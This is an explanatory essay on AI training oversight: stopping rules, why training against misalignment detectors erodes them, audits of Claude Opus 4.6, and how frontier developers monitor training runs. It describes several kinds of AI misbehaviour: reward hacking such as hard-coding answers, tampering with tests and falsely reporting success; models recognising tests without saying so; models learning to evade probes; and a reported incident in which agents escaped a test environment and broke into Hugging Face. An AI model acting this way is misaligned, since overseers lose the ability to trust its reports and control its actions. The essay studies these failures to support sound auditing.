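These considerations favour using a counterfactual test mainly to stop or roll back a run. The test then influences few decisions and stays informative for longer. Using the test to filter training data applies far more selection pressure. If the developer drops every task on which hiding the tests changes the model's behaviour, what remains will be mostly honest work and hacks that don't depend on the visible tests.

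Using the result as a reward applies the most pressure, and it can also reinforce bad behaviour. If a developer rewarded the model for behaving the same whether or not it can see the tests, a model that solved the problem both times would earn the reward, but so would one that failed both times or one that had memorised the expected answers.

### Setting stopping rules in advance

A developer who has already spent a large part of the budget will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Writing the rules before training makes that harder. For the coding model they might look like this:

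| Result, confirmed on new tasks | Action |
|---|---|
| Hard-coding is at least 5 points higher than in the control | Roll back two checkpoints and change the tasks or the penalty |
| The probe's scores fall but audited hard-coding doesn't | Stop using the probe in training |
| A new probe's AUC is at least 10 points lower than in the control | Stop using the probe in training and check the other readers |
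| Honest solutions are at least 5 points less common than in the control | Reduce the penalty |
| Any of these happens again after two rollbacks | End the run |

The developer rolls back two checkpoints in case the alarm was late, like the four that Nghiem and colleagues recorded. The limit on rollbacks keeps the developer from retrying until a model happens to pass.

Testing at 20 checkpoints raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many edits does. To keep the overall chance at about 5%, the developer needs a significance threshold of about 0.25% at each checkpoint, which requires a difference of about three standard errors. The same standard error formula applies when the developer compares the policy with the control on the same tasks. With 300 tasks and 10 samples of each, three standard errors come to about 5 points. A smaller rise would go undetected at any one checkpoint,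 but the developer can watch for a rise that persists across checkpoints.

The rules also need to define "no change", because a noisy test can miss a real change. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. Suppose the developer is willing to accept a difference of up to 5 points from the control. With a standard error of 1.7 points, a 95% interval extends about 3.4 points on each side of the estimate, so the developer can rule out a difference larger than 5 points only if the measured difference is below about 1.6 points. Kaplan also found that the effects of harmful training were concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour and would not have shown up in an overall score. The rules should therefore set separate limits for hard-coding, tampering with tests and false reports of success.

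Whenever a test result changes the training run, the developer should record which test it was, so that whoever audits the finished model knows which tests have already influenced it.

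## Judging the finished model

When training ends, the developer must decide whether to release the model based on its test results. These results are more reliable if the developer used the tests only to reject bad models than if the model was trained on the tests.

### What a passed test is worth

MacDermott's example from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* is easier to extend if we count models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are aligned, and the test passes 90 of those and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A candidate that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned.

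Training against the test leaves the chance near 10% if, as MacDermott assumes, every misaligned model that fails has nearly the same weights as one that passes. A penalty for failing then only has to change the weights of the 810 detectable models slightly to make them pass.

MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them, without warning, to translate a sentence. The other puts the same sentence on a poster in advance, so anyone who wants the money can look up the translation.

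MacDermott concedes that the 10% isn't a mathematical result, since nobody can be sure how a penalty will change training. The figure describes a test that is much easier to evade than to satisfy honestly. Training against a detector can sometimes do better, as Wong and colleagues reduced hacking with a probe fitted to real hacks.

A second test's overall accuracy matters less than how well it does on the misaligned models that passed the first. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it passes 81 of the 90 remaining aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, which raises the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, the same 180 models pass and the chance stays at 50%. If it catches half of the remaining misaligned models and still passes 90% of the aligned ones, the chance is 64%.

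Rejecting candidates is expensive, though, because with these numbers a developer would have to train 5.6 candidates on average to get one that passes the first test, and 11 to get one that passes both. MacDermott also accepts that the true numbers may be worse. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, passing a test raises the chance that a candidate is aligned to 2%. The candidate would have to pass seven independent tests of that quality to bring the chance above 50%.

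The candidates may not be independent either. A commenter on MacDermott's post expects that either alignment is fairly easy and many training methods work, or it is hard and almost none do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of a developer's methods work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, 10% of the methods still work, and if the first candidate passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if five candidates fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only about a 6% chance of being aligned, because the five failures suggest that none of the methods work. A reviewer can't interpret a pass without knowing how many candidates the developer discarded first.

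### Measuring shared blind spots

Nobody knows the pass rates for a real alignment test. A developer can estimate them by planting faults in some models, mixing these with normal models, and asking auditors to find the faulty ones. If the auditors find 18 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate is 68%, a passing candidate in MacDermott's example would have a 24% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

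Training a small model against one test can show whether another test misses the same failures. Suppose the coding model writes 1,000 hacks in 10,000 attempts, and a language model that reviews the code catches 900 of them. After training against a probe, the coding model writes 100 hacks in the same number of attempts, and the reviewer catches 60. The reviewer now misses 40% of hacks instead of 10%, so it is a worse check on the probe than it first seemed. But the training still helped, because the number of hacks the reviewer misses fell from 100 to 40.

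The developer can then check how many of the original 1,000 hacks that the probe missed are caught by the reviewer. If the reviewer catches only about 60% of them, the two detectors tended to miss the same hacks from the start. If it catches 90%, training has produced new hacks that both tend to miss, and comparing the detectors on the original model would not have predicted this. This comparison also needs a control run.

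Wong and colleagues' experiment with language-model judges is the closest example so far. The judges they kept out of training lost most of the accuracy that the training judge lost, so another judge of that kind would provide much weaker evidence than an independent test. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a wide range of detectors. AuditBench, a collection of models trained to have hidden faults, would suit this comparison because researchers already know each model's fault.

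### What an internal audit found in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several of the findings and other evidence that supports them.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that Russian was the user's first language. The user's mention of vodka does not seem to explain the switch, because references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

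The researchers looked at five such transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all of them, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model started writing in it. This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

The faulty data is good evidence because it could teach exactly this behaviour, and anyone with access can check it without trusting the autoencoder. The autoencoder's contribution is less clear. A researcher who saw Russian answers to English prompts might have searched for mismatched training examples anyway, and Karvonen and colleagues found that language models could often guess the causes of such behaviour from a description alone. Retraining without the faulty examples would test the explanation most directly.

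The audit also found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

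Both results would also occur if the descriptions only reflected how artificial the text looked. The results are reasonable evidence that the autoencoder detects something related to testing, but they don't show that the model behaved better because of it. Anthropic tested this more directly with steering experiments on earlier models.

In a simpler case, the researchers tested whether changing a description would change what the model did. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. At a high enough strength, this worked about half the time, and the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. So the description captured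 something that affected the rhyme, though this doesn't validate the readings about testing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could use the autoencoder were better at finding the root cause, and could succeed without seeing the training data. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* notes that this answers a criticism of earlier work, in which sparse autoencoders had mostly helped auditors search the training data for incriminating text. It rates the new tool as good enough to suggest hypotheses in pre-release audits if someone validates them independently. The Opus 4.6 results support that use, but they give much less reason to treat the absence of a worrying description as evidence that a model is safe.

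### What developers disclose

As of late 2026, no frontier developer appears to have disclosed that it trains a released model on internal signals. Companies have said much more about using these signals to monitor and audit models.

OpenAI monitors training as it happens with classifiers that read the model's activations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these classifiers check every token the model generates and send possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, the sequence of events and any available reasoning. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first of four automated layers, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further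 automated investigation.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI replayed its records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. In September, it flagged a real breach of a training environment within 15 minutes. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

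If a probe's alert leads a developer to change or restart a training run, an auditor who later uses the same probe needs to know about it.

#### What graders may see

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes this as a goal it is working towards.

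The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitoring of that reasoning. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block further progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not how companies deploy the finished model.

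The newspaper reports no similar rule for activations. A developer could keep all written reasoning away from its graders and still put a probe score in the reward, which might be just as damaging to later audits. A written rule is also limited evidence that a particular run followed it, since OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning while it had a policy against doing so.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Because this definition does not include activations, a model could keep its score on such a measure while its activations became harder to read.

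#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has used several kinds of internal evidence in its audits. It steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 away from the belief that they were being tested, used natural-language autoencoders on Opus 4.6, and included internal readings in its audit of Opus 5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a natural-language autoencoder revealed unspoken reasoning about grading in transcripts from training. A developer would be tempted to train away this sort of finding.

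Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also built probes to detect people misusing their models. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both first use a probe that takes little compute, then send suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system checks both the prompt and the response for signs of work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's checks only the prompt, for signs of cyberattacks. Neither was designed to detect misalignment, so we can infer little from their success about whether a probe would keep working if reinforcement learning pushed a model to evade it.

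None of the three companies appears to have published a full list of the internal signals that influenced a released model's training, including signals used to filter data or decide whether to restart a run. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell which of the readings in an audit were held out of training.

#### Outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz describes their roles in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures existing monitors may have missed. It will be able to sample from checkpoints and see training rollouts and monitoring records. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

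Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will assess whether training gave the models an incentive to do so. OpenAI will give Apollo records of training interventions, which could show whether an internal signal influenced a run. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

Goodfire will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve safety. This may make the models better, but it also means Goodfire's readings will influence training, so someone else would need a different set of readings to check the result. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

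He also complains that the assessors have far less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. For internal signals, the second problem seems more serious. An assessor can test whether a probe works on the finished model, but must examine the training process to find out whether the company kept the probe out of it.

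### A checklist for reviewers

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the developer's alignment and control measures. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect any reasoning about it. The first and last claims are connected, because if training penalised whatever a detector flagged, the developer needs another detector to support the last one.

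Reviewers can apply the same approach to hard-coding or any other misbehaviour that an internal signal was meant to reduce:

| What to find out | What to ask the developer for |
|---|---|
| Which signals influenced training | Every use of a signal in rewards, losses, labels, data filters, steering and decisions to stop or restart, and the number of candidates discarded |
| Which measures the developer held out | Logs showing that no training decision used them, their accuracy before and after training, and tests for blind spots they share with the training signal |
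| What the signal changed | A control run without the signal, compared at the same distance from the starting model and repeated on smaller models |
| Whether the signal still tracks a cause | Prompt edits and activation interventions on the finished model, with random directions and unrelated tasks as controls |
| What the tests could have missed | Detection rates for planted faults of each kind, checks of randomly chosen rollouts, and a list of conditions nobody tested |

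A developer may be unable to supply everything in the table. Without a control run, for example, the reviewer can still judge whether the finished model behaves well, but can't attribute that behavior to the internal signal. If a supposedly held-out probe has no logs, the reviewer should give more weight to tests the developer could not have used, such as new tasks written after training ended.

The last row is the hardest to complete. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen programs and finds no hard-coding. If the check catches every hack, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 1%. If it catches only 60% of hacks, the limit rises to about 1.7%. But the sample could easily miss a model that hard-codes only when a project uses one unusual testing tool. If that tool appears in one task in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 programs uses it. To find this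 fault, someone has to think of testing that tool, or have a held-out reading that points to it.
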